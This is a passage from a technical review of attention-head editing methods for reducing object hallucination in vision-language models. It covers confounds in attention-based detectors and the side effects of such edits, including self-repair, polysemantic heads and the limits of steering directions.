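| 0–4 | 31.0% | 77.1% | 24.6% | 75.2% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 76.4% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 77.5% | – | – |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 77.2% | – | – |
| 19–31 | – | – | 51.6% | 76.1% |

Editing late layers had almost no effect. Editing layers 5 to 18 gave the lowest CHAIR scores, and both groups present these layers as the best place to intervene, but that range contains 14 layers and the early range only five. Editing the five early layers produced about four-fifths of the middle layers' gain with the mean method and nearly nine-tenths with SADI. Early edits therefore had the larger effect per layer, which fits the finding that SPIN's benefit in the same model depends on the first few layers. A test with equal numbers of layers would be needed to show that the middle layers are the best place to intervene.

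The results for PAI are also a reason not to use one fixed rule for all models. When Liu and colleagues extended the edit to the shallow layers, LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR fell further, from 24.6% to 20.6%, but F1 dropped by four points. In Shikra, the same change raised CHAIR from 37.2% back to 56.4%, about the same as in the unedited model.

### Correcting a head without a consensus

Other recent methods avoid the minority problem, at least partly, by comparing a head with something other than its neighbours.

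Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, compare each head's attention to the real image with its attention to a meaningless one. When they gave InstructBLIP a black image, less than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's influence on the output. Since all parts of a black image look the same, this preference must come from the model. Their method, CAAC, records each head's attention to a meaningless image and divides the head's attention to the real image by those values.

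Suppose a head gives three patches 60%, 20% and 20% of its image attention on a blank picture, and 60%, 30% and 10% on a real one. CAAC divides the second set by the first and rescales the results to total 100%, which gives 33%, 50% and 17%. The second patch now ranks first because its share was higher on the real picture than on the blank one. CAAC then blends the corrected shares with the original ones. With equal weights, the result is 47%, 40% and 13%. The rescaling is essential, but the published formula doesn't achieve it. As printed, the formula would severely shrink the head's total attention to the image.

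In the earlier example, the ball head would keep its focus under CAAC unless it also attended to that position in blank pictures. CAAC would correct the background head's error only if it also appeared with blank pictures, so it would miss an error caused by the particular image.

CAAC also strengthens attention to the image as a whole, but only when the most likely next word has a probability $p$ below 25%. The model then repeats the step with its image logits multiplied by $\lambda = p + 1.5\,(1-p)$, which is 1.4 when $p$ is 20%. Unlike PAI's absolute value, this multiplication pushes negative logits further down, so it can reduce a head's attention to the image. About 14% of tokens needed the second pass.

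With CAAC, LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR fell from 55.2% to 39.2%. Recall was nearly unchanged (73.8% and 73.9%), and the average description became about a fifth shorter. Fazli and colleagues applied the blank-image correction to only the first ten layers because using it in all layers produced incoherent or truncated text.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, rebalance attention between text and image within selected heads. They find 20 heads by ablation, as Yang and colleagues do. When a head's attention to text passes a threshold, they multiply its attention weights on text by 0.1 and those on image tokens by 3.5. They also move each weight 30% of the way towards the average weight in the same head, which flattens extreme peaks. The average is taken over tokens within one head, so no head influences another.

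Most of the improvement came from the rebalancing, which on its own lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR from 51.8% to 32.1%. Flattening attention by itself lowered it only to 48.6%, and the two together lowered it to 28.8%.

Jo and colleagues' method compares a head's output with what the same head would produce if it could not read the image at that step. Let $b$ be the head's share of attention on image tokens, $I$ the average of the image values it reads, and $T$ the average of everything else. The normal output is $bI + (1-b)T$. If the head may not read image tokens, softmax redistributes their share and the output is exactly $T$. The difference is

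$$\big(bI + (1-b)T\big) - T = b\,(I - T)$$

Adding $\gamma$ times this difference multiplies the image share by $1 + \gamma$ and subtracts the added weight from the other tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, Jo and colleagues used $\gamma = 2.4$, which raises an image share of 20% to 68%. At this value, the total weight on the other tokens would become negative for any head whose image share starts above 29%.

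They therefore remove the part of the difference that points along $T$. Within one head, this cancels the subtraction of $T$ completely and leaves

$$r = bI + (1-b)T + \gamma\, b\, I_\perp$$

where $I_\perp$ is the part of $I$ that is perpendicular to $T$. The text contribution stays as it was, and the edit adds only image content that differs in direction from the text.

This result complicates the explanation that edits work mainly by weakening the influence of text. Yang and colleagues strengthened the image part of a few hallucination heads without reducing the text part, and it did not help. Jo and colleagues did something similar across whole layers, and LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR fell from 56.2% to 21.0% with captions of up to 128 tokens. Adding image content may work if the edit covers enough heads or includes heads that read the image well. Normalisation of the residual stream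 may also still reduce the influence of text indirectly.

The same edit made LLaVA less likely to confirm that an object was present. On POPE's random questions, the precision of its "yes" answers rose from 89.7% to 95.9%, but it recognised only 80% of the objects present, down from 89%.

### Following attention from layer to layer

Lyu and colleagues do use a map shared by all heads, but they build it from changes in attention. This is meant to filter out sinks, the uninformative tokens that dominate an ordinary average of attention. Their method, PADE, averages the attention shares of all heads in each layer $l$ to get $\bar A_{l,j}$ and then keeps only the increases between consecutive layers:

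$$P_j = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} \max\big(0,\; \bar A_{l,j} - \bar A_{l-1,j}\big)$$

Suppose a sink gets 30% of the attention in each of four layers, while a patch showing a dog gets 1%, 5%, 2% and 8%. The sink never gains attention, so its score is zero. The dog patch gains 4 percentage points, then loses 3, then gains 6. The loss counts as zero, so its score is the average of 4, 0 and 6, or about 3.3 points. Averaging the attention itself would rank the sink far higher, at 30% against 4%. But a sink whose attention fluctuates would still get a positive score.

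PADE adds this map to the image logits of every head in the final layer. For each head, it first multiplies the map by the median absolute deviation of the head's image logits, which is the typical distance of those logits from their median. This measure is much less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation. The scaling is essential because the raw map is tiny compared with the logits. Without scaling, LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentence-level CHAIR was 54.9%, compared with 55.1% for the unedited model and 48.6% for the complete method.

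Lyu and colleagues also try to preserve attention to the user's request and the text the model has already written. When PADE raises the image logits, it lowers the system prompt's logits by the average increase, so that more of the added attention comes from the system prompt. Leaving out this step raised CHAIR only slightly, to 49.2%, but CHAIR doesn't test whether a model follows complex instructions.

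PADE worked best in the final layer, where the mean method had no benefit. The two edits use different maps and were tested with different decoding, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they make it unlikely that one range of layers is best for every method.

PADE still dilutes signals that appear in only a few heads, because it averages the heads before it checks for increases in attention. If one head in a layer of 32 moves 64% of its attention to the ball while the others stay the same, the ball's average rises by only 2 percentage points.

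## When attention averaged over heads misleads

An average over heads also supplies much of the evidence for raising attention to the image in the first place. Jiang and colleagues, who developed the mean method, compared 4,397 real objects with 1,842 invented ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 2,000 COCO images. For each object word, they took the share of attention $S^{l,h}$ that head $h$ in layer $l$ gave to the image, averaged it over the heads and added up layers 5 to 18:

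$$\text{SVAR} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H} S^{l,h}$$

Real objects scored higher than invented ones, and the score alone separated the two with an AUROC of about 74%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random real object above a random invented one, so guessing gives 50%. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weak attention leads to hallucination by limiting how much visual information reaches the object word.

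In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) challenge this reading using 5,000 COCO images and the same model and layers. They also averaged over all heads, but only over the 20 image patches with the most attention. Across all mentions, real objects again got more attention than invented ones. But at most positions in the caption, invented objects got at least as much attention as real objects at the same position.

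### Early and late objects

The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups changes direction once a third factor splits them. Here the factor is position. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, for real and invented objects alike, and invented objects tend to come later. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

| | Real objects | Invented objects |
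|---|---|---|
| Image attention early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Image attention late in the caption | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of mentions that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average over all mentions | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The average for real objects is $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.26$, and for invented ones $0.2 \times 0.32 + 0.8 \times 0.12 = 0.16$. Invented objects get more attention in both parts of the caption, yet their average is much lower because most of them come late. If 80% of them came early, their average would be 0.28, above that of the real objects. In general, with $y$ for real or invented and $t$ for position,

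$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\; \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

and the overall gap can come entirely from the weights $p(t \mid y)$.

Softmax accounts for at least part of the fall in image attention. Attention weights must sum to one, and the number of image tokens is fixed, while every new word adds another token that shares the total. *IKOD* (2025) calls this dilution and finds the overall pattern in eight models. Invented objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones and got 0.1% to 9.7% less image attention on average.

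Hallucinated objects may appear late for a different reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that models name large, obvious objects first and leave small or unclear ones, which are easier to get wrong, until later. The model may also infer further objects from those it has already named.

### First and repeated mentions

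Repetition also distorts the comparison, but in the opposite direction. A word attends more to the image when it first names an object than when it names it again. Models usually mention an invented object only once but often mention a real one several times, so a larger share of the mentions of invented objects are first mentions, which raises their average attention to the image.

Suppose that at some position every first mention of an object gets an attention value of 0.20 and every repeat gets 0.10, whether the object is real or not. If 60% of the real mentions and 90% of the invented ones are first mentions, the average is 0.16 for real objects and 0.19 for invented ones. The invented objects seem to draw more attention, although nothing about the image explains the difference.

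When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the extra attention for invented objects largely disappeared, so it came mostly from repetition. First mentions of real and invented objects got nearly the same attention in the first ten layers, but in the last ten, the invented ones sometimes got more.

### Position alone as a detector

If averaged attention mainly reflects position, then counting words should detect inventions about as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 COCO images with six models. They scored only the first mention of each object, which removes the effect of repetition. The table gives the AUROC of each detector:

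| Model | Position in the caption | SVAR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.2% | 76.2% |

In the three older models, position does as well as attention without using the image. SVAR is four to five points better in the other three, so averaged attention may carry some additional evidence there. SVAR also did better on LLaVA-1.5-7B than the 74% that Jiang and colleagues reported. The difference may be partly due to repeated mentions, if they included them, because repeats are mostly real objects with little image attention.

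A correlation with position doesn't prove that SVAR depends on it, so Chen, Yang and colleagues also changed position directly. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted the sentences before them. Deletion also removes content, so they compared it with replacing those sentences with neutral text unrelated to the image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the resulting change in SVAR.

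They then kept the captions and replaced each image with a plain grey one. SVAR separated real from invented objects almost as well as before, so its success can't have depended on visual evidence. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, the invented objects moved towards the start of the captions, and SVAR's performance dropped close to chance.

Attention to text has the same problem. *AdaIAT* (2026) reports that in layers 5 to 18, real and invented objects differ more in their attention to the text already written than in their attention to the image. Attention per token of that text is typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for invented ones. But this average falls as the caption grows, even if a head's total attention to the caption stays the same. A head that gives the caption 20% of its attention averages 1% per token after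 20 tokens and 0.25% after 80. Real objects could therefore have higher values simply because they come earlier.

The total attention to earlier text can grow with position even while the attention per token shrinks. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested a detector that uses this total and attributed about 98% of its response to position. When a model invents content, its total attention to text can therefore seem too high and its attention per token too low, although both may mostly reflect position in the caption.

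### Attention sinks in images

Averaging also hides how much of the attention goes to sinks, the uninformative tokens that PADE tries to filter out. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that image sinks stay in the same places whatever word the model is writing, and that they resemble the sinks in text-only models, such as the first token in the sequence.

They identify a sink by extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of its residual stream. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, which the underlying language model also uses for its text sinks. The measure compares the larger of the two with the typical size of all $D$ dimensions:

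$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink when $\phi$ is at least 20. In a 4,096-dimensional vector, this means a single dimension accounts for about a tenth or more of the squared length.

When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the image sinks, performance hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. This is because a head copies little from a sink. For example, a head might give 40% of its attention to a sink and 10% to a patch showing a dog. If the vector from the sink has length 0.1 and the one from the dog patch has length 1, the sink contributes 0.04 and the dog patch 0.10. An attention map would show the sink as four times as important, even though the dog patch contributes more.

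Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, find such tokens in another way, by applying the logit lens to each image token in every layer. Patches of a phone begin to yield words like "phone" after layer 20, while certain background patches yield the same meaningless string, such as "kwiet", across layers. These "inert tokens" make up about 1% of the image tokens, but three-quarters of them are among the 5% that receive the most attention.

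The two definitions overlap only partly, as about 43% of the inert tokens don't meet Kang and colleagues' criterion. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that their definition is more accurate because it better predicts which tokens stay among the ten most attended during the first five steps of a caption. But their procedure already uses attention from the first ten steps to choose its meaningless words, so the test favours their definition. About 79% of each kind of token lie in the background, compared with 69% of random image tokens.

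Attention sinks help explain how total image attention can be equal for real and invented objects even when its distribution differs. Among the 300 heads with the most image attention, inert image tokens took a larger share of that attention when the object was invented than when it was real. Dilution by text can't directly cause this difference, because the share is calculated from image attention alone. The share could still vary with the object's position in the caption for other reasons, and Chen, Li and colleagues pooled objects from all parts of the caption.

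Misdirected attention can also go to patches that aren't sinks. *Same Attention, Different Truths* applied the logit lens to the patches with the most attention in layers 20 to 27. For a suitcase that was in the image, these patches yielded word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For a mobile phone that the model invented, the model had attended to a blurred patch on the ground, which yielded nothing related to phones.

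The researchers then masked the patches that received the most attention and had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the image again. About two-thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. These seem to depend on something ambiguous in the picture, while those that remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, seem to come from which objects usually appear together. Some of the hallucinations that disappeared might also have done so if other patches had been masked, since any change to the image can alter the text.

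### What separate heads still reveal

Attention can still be a useful signal when its average over heads is not. Suppose head A puts 40% of its attention on the image when the model mentions a real object and 20% when it mentions an invented one, while head B does the reverse. Their average is 30% in both cases, but either head alone separates the two groups perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues' own results already suggested this. When they trained a small network on the separate image shares of all heads in layers 5 to 18, AUROC rose to 90.2%, from about 74% for the average. A network trained on the first five layers alone reached 89.6%. But attention varies with position, so such a network could partly be inferring position from the heads.

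HaloProbe's detector deals with this by learning from two sources separately. One network estimates the probability $g$ that an object is real from only its position and how often the caption has mentioned it. Another gives an estimate $f$ from 4,102 inputs, nearly all of them the strength and spread of each head's attention to its top patches. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and invented objects for each combination of position and repetition, so these facts can't serve as a shortcut. The detector then combines the estimates:

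$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal signals suggest that an object is invented ($f = 0.3$) but it appears early in the caption, where most objects are real ($g = 0.9$), the combined probability that it is real is 79%. Later in the caption, where $g = 0.6$, the same signals give 39%. Some of the detector's inputs come from the step after the object word, so it can assess a word only once the model has written it. Zohrabi and colleagues use the detector to choose between candidate captions or correct finished ones, because they found that editing attention made the text more repetitive.

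They also replaced groups of inputs with random noise to see which ones the detector needs:

| Inputs to HaloProbe on LLaVA-1.5-7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5% |
| Without attention | 82.8% |
| Without word scores | 92.9% |
| Without position and repetition | 92.1% |
| Only position and repetition | 81.7% |

Attention separated by head is clearly the most valuable input. The 92.1% reached without position and repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the heads' attention may itself reveal position. In a stricter test, on data where position no longer predicted whether an object was real, the internal network still reached 87.7%. This is good evidence of a signal beyond position.

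That signal has limits. For a harder test, Zohrabi and colleagues chose invented objects from unusually early positions and real objects from unusually late ones. The detector's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way. When they used the detector to remove objects from captions, position and repetition mattered more than the detailed attention inputs. Sentence-level CHAIR was 17.6% with all inputs, 20.0% without detailed attention and 37.4% without position and repetition.

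### Why an edit can still work

The confounding analysis weakens the case for using averaged attention to detect hallucinations, as well as the main evidence that too little attention causes them. It doesn't invalidate the measured drops in CHAIR, which came from changing the model and comparing its captions, so an edit may work even if its developers are wrong about why.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that attention heads can be useful for detecting hallucinations even when editing them doesn't reduce hallucinations. The heads in layers 19 to 26 could be used to detect hallucinations with an AUROC of 87.3%, but increasing attention to the image in those layers did not change the CHAIR score.

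The sinks are another case. If they caused inventions by absorbing attention, taking attention away from them should help. Chen, Li and colleagues added a penalty on attention to the sinks to their main edit and tried it at four strengths. None helped: sentence-level CHAIR was between 19.0% and 20.2%, against 18.2% without the penalty. They call the penalty harmful, though the largest difference is only ten captions out of 500.

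Kang and colleagues instead move 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, in heads that already attend mainly to meaningful patches. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentence-level CHAIR only from 45.0% to 43.2%. When they edited every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks in that test. The edit also takes attention from text sinks such as the opening token, which may be why it does so much more damage than blocking the image sinks alone. Sinks may absorb a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to add to the output.

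Knowing about sinks does help in choosing heads. Chen, Li and colleagues' main edit adds the average over a layer's heads, as the mean method does, but only in 450 selected heads. They compared two ways of selecting them in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Heads edited | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 14.2% | 76.4% |
| Most attention to the image | 7.8% | 4.4% | 65.8% |
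| Most attention to the image, inert tokens excluded | 18.2% | 3.8% | 76.7% |

Selecting heads by total image attention gives a better sentence-level CHAIR score than the other selection, but much of the apparent gain came from naming fewer things. Its instance-level score is slightly worse, and if that score and F1 count the same mentions, its captions included only about 50% of the objects present, compared with 64% for the other selection.

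Dilution could still explain why raising image attention works. If a long caption weakens the image's influence on every later word, real and invented objects at the same position would both have low image attention, and comparing them would show no difference. Restoring image attention late in the caption might then prevent errors. However, dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the prompt that put small objects first made LLaVA-1.5-13B invent objects near the start of its captions, before much text had accumulated.

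## Why an edit to a few heads changes other behaviour

These edits reduce hallucination, but they also unintentionally change other behaviour. At least six mechanisms can contribute, and a single edit can involve several of them. Some follow directly from how a transformer computes. Others would explain side effects that researchers have observed, but haven't been shown to cause them.

### Attention taken from other tokens

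Raising the logits of image tokens reduces a head's attention to every other token. If the image tokens' combined share rises from 20% to 40%, every other token loses a quarter of its share. The word "plate", which may lead the model to add a fork, loses the same proportion as the words "in one sentence" in the user's request, so weakening a language habit this way also weakens everything else the head reads from text.

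The competition follows from arithmetic, but it is only plausible that it causes much of the damage to fluency or instruction following. A token's lower share of attention matters only if the head was copying something useful from that token. Competition also can't explain every side effect. The method of Jo and colleagues keeps each head's text contribution constant, yet it made LLaVA recognise fewer of the objects that were present. Edits to head outputs, such as ITI's, don't alter the edited head's attention.

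### Heads that serve several purposes

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialise in a topic. They collected a head's outputs over many inputs and approximated them as sums of word directions, the vectors the model uses in its last step to score each word. Their algorithm picks the direction that best matches the outputs, refits the sum and repeats, typically 50 times. A head ranks high for countries if the directions for country names alone reproduce much of the variation in its outputs. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, which removes each head's contribution and then subtracts it again.

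In Mistral-7B, a text-only model, reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) clearly reduced accuracy on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on the other questions fell more slowly, while reversing random heads had no significant effect. The lower accuracy on the other questions doesn't prove that the heads have a second function, because many of those questions also require knowledge about countries.

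A test on images gives better evidence. Basile and colleagues selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B for recognising handwritten digits or house numbers. Reversing these heads also significantly reduced the model's accuracy on traffic signs, which look different but often contain numbers. Editing the heads to change how the model reads house numbers would therefore also change how it reads speed limits.

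Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from captions. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, stayed above 80% of its original value. Some of the drop must come from the intended removal of colour words, since human captions mention colours. Strengthening the colour heads fivefold turned "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" into "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater". The new caption has more colours but omits the dog's size and breed, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

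Heads that carry information about objects in a scene may be especially hard to edit selectively. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of children's conversations, with separate tokens for things in the scene and for spoken words. In one example, a single head carried information from the horse in the scene to the position where the model predicted the word "horse". If such a head also carries information about a book or a box in other scenes, weakening it to stop the model from inventing one object would also weaken the information about real ones.

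A component can also appear to have several functions when it has one output that is useful in several contexts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Neurons often activate on unrelated inputs, but they added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This result may not carry over to heads, because a neuron writes along one fixed direction and a head can write along 64 or more.

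The experiments on digits and traffic signs show that tasks share heads, but not whether a shared head performs one computation that several tasks need or several different ones. If it performs one, editing the head should affect related tasks, which a developer could guess and test. Side effects are harder to predict if it performs several, because the edit could then affect any task.

### Later components compensate for a changed head

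Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for an athlete's sport, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the original answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network.

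McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for the effect, although an earlier explanation was that models learn such redundancy from it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They compare the change in the correct word's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that score:

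$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds what the head contributed, so the model predicts better without it. Later components can also get worse when a head is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" and did not study it, but it matters at least as much as repair for side effects.

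Part of the repair requires no reaction from any other head or neuron. Before the model scores the words, normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

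Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Using a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

An important head can look unimportant if other heads compensate when it is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help the model write "Mary", which scores 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing all three changes this lead by only 0.28 points, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual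 effects.

A backup head may have almost no effect when a researcher removes it from an intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect $E$ of removing each head $u$ twice, once with the main heads $M$ in place and once without them:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid M\ \text{removed}) - E(u \mid M\ \text{in place})$$

This score identified the known backups with an AUROC of 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. AUROC fell to about 40% when other groups of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage to the model, so the backups responded to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

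Yang and colleagues compute their contrastive score by removing one head at a time. A head could therefore score close to zero but start to promote invented objects once an edit suppresses the heads ranked above it.

### A backup or a standing counterweight

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a reaction is a connection that was active all along. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the signal with that of the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the verdict followed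 approximately a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with $c = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ normally contributes −2, opposing the verdict. It contributes +1 when the core signal is removed and +4 when the signal is reversed. Comparing the model only before and after removal would suggest that the component had started supporting the verdict in response, although it followed the same rule throughout.

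The core neurons could influence 81 components. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights with a negative $\gamma$. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's "Mary" task. Seven followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

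The two accounts differ in what they predict for steering: a dormant backup would respond only once a head had largely failed, while a counterweight would respond in proportion to even a mild edit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports evidence that compensation doesn't require complete removal. It still occurred when the researchers rounded selected heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, which weakens the heads but leaves them active. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL outright, the repair came to 0.97 points. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from normalisation and from heads that normally suppress the answer.

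These experiments show compensation in text-only models. Compensation could plausibly cause side effects too, because the components that change their output presumably also contribute to other behaviour. The experiments did not test this, because they measured only how much of the original answer survived.

### Activations outside the usual range

A strong edit can produce activations that no input would produce, and training does not teach a model to handle them sensibly. Even setting a component to zero can have this effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the midpoint is 4 and the normal range runs from 3 to 5. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −4, far past a complete reversal. For the false statement, it is a dose of +4, which makes the signal for "false" four times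 as strong instead of removing it.

Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were close to linear only within the normal range and levelled off beyond a full reversal. Doubling a strong edit may therefore have little further effect on one component while still changing others.

Rushing and Nanda show that the method used to remove a head also affects the result. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, replacing the output with zeros shortened the residual stream vector on every token they examined. Replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text shortened the vector on 91% of tokens. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been raising that score itself. This head was in the last layer, where no later component could change its output in response, so only normalisation could have caused the rise. They suggest not replacing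 outputs with zeros, or keeping the normalisation factor fixed during the test.

Adding a steering vector has the opposite effect on scale. If the stream has length $L$ and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length $a$, normalisation shrinks everything else to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (a/L)^2}}$$

of its former size. A vector as long as the stream itself leaves 71%, and one three times as long leaves 32%. Later components then read a fainter version of all the information that was already there, including information unrelated to the edit.

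Edits to attention logits are more constrained, since a head's output remains a weighted average of the values it attends to. But they can still produce weights that the head would never produce on its own. Zohrabi and colleagues argue that methods which amplify image attention make captions less fluent by moving the model out of its "standard operating regime". This is plausible, but less fluent captions alone can't confirm it, because reduced attention to text could have the same effect. Confirming it would require comparing edits that are equally beneficial but change the activations by different amounts.

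### Edits that persist after they stop

Stored keys and values can carry an edit's effects to later tokens. Suppose a developer edits one head in layer 10 at one token. That token's keys and values in layer 10 stay the same, because the model computes them before the head adds its output to the residual stream, but those in layer 11 and above can all change. If the developer then switches off the edit, the changed keys and values remain in memory, and later tokens still attend to them.

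The text a model has already written is a second route by which an edit can change other behaviour. Huang points out that once a model has named the wrong person, adjusting its later word choices may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. Correcting the error requires going back to the name. This route can be strong. Liu and colleagues found "text inertia", in which the earlier text alone was often enough to make a model repeat an invented object.

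The small effects of an edit accumulate as the model generates text. If an edit changes the chosen token at 2% of positions, independently of each other, then 64% of 50-token captions will contain at least one change. The model generates everything after the first change from a different text. An edit meant to remove a fork from a caption can therefore alter a later sentence about the window, even if it has no direct influence on how the model describes windows.

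The location of an edit determines which route matters. An edit in the final layer, such as PADE's, can't alter any stored keys or values because there is no later layer to compute them. It affects later text only through the words it changes. An edit applied only to the prompt affects later text first through the stored keys and values, and then also through the words. ITI adds a new edit at every generated token, so it uses both routes.

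Both routes follow from the architecture, but how much each contributes is not known. To compare them, a researcher could isolate the effect of the words by giving the edited text to an unedited model with no stored values, and isolate the effect of the stored values by making the edited model write the original text.

### Hewitt's test of steering directions

Steering would be easier to control if each direction had one meaning. The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. As Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, describes it, the length of a vector corresponds to the strength of its concept, and adding vectors combines their concepts. If both claims were strictly true, a larger $\alpha$ would give more of the same behaviour, and adding two steering vectors would give both behaviours.

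Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts in common language models. He trained the vectors by gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. In the first experiment, he trained a single direction $v$ together with four strengths:

$$\alpha_1 v \rightarrow \text{task 1}, \quad \alpha_2 v \rightarrow \text{task 2}, \quad \alpha_3 v \rightarrow \text{task 3}, \quad \alpha_4 v \rightarrow \text{task 4}$$

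At each strength, the vector steered the model towards one task and not the other three. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, $v_1$ steered the model towards one task and $v_2$ towards another, but $v_1 + v_2$ steered it towards an unrelated third task.

A simple network shows how this is possible. Let three neurons respond to a steering strength $\alpha$, each staying at zero until $\alpha$ passes its own threshold, and combine them as

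$$f(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha - 1) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 2) + \max(0, \alpha - 3)$$

The result is 0 at $\alpha = 1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha = 2$, and is 0 again from $\alpha = 3$ upwards. Another group of neurons with higher thresholds could respond only near $\alpha = 5$ and produce a different behaviour. A large model has many thousands of neurons, so gradient descent has many such combinations to use.

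One objection is that Hewitt searched for directions with this property, and vectors made by averaging activations might not have it. Hewitt replies that such averages are also odd in high-dimensional spaces, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He argues that anyone who considers some vectors more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples.

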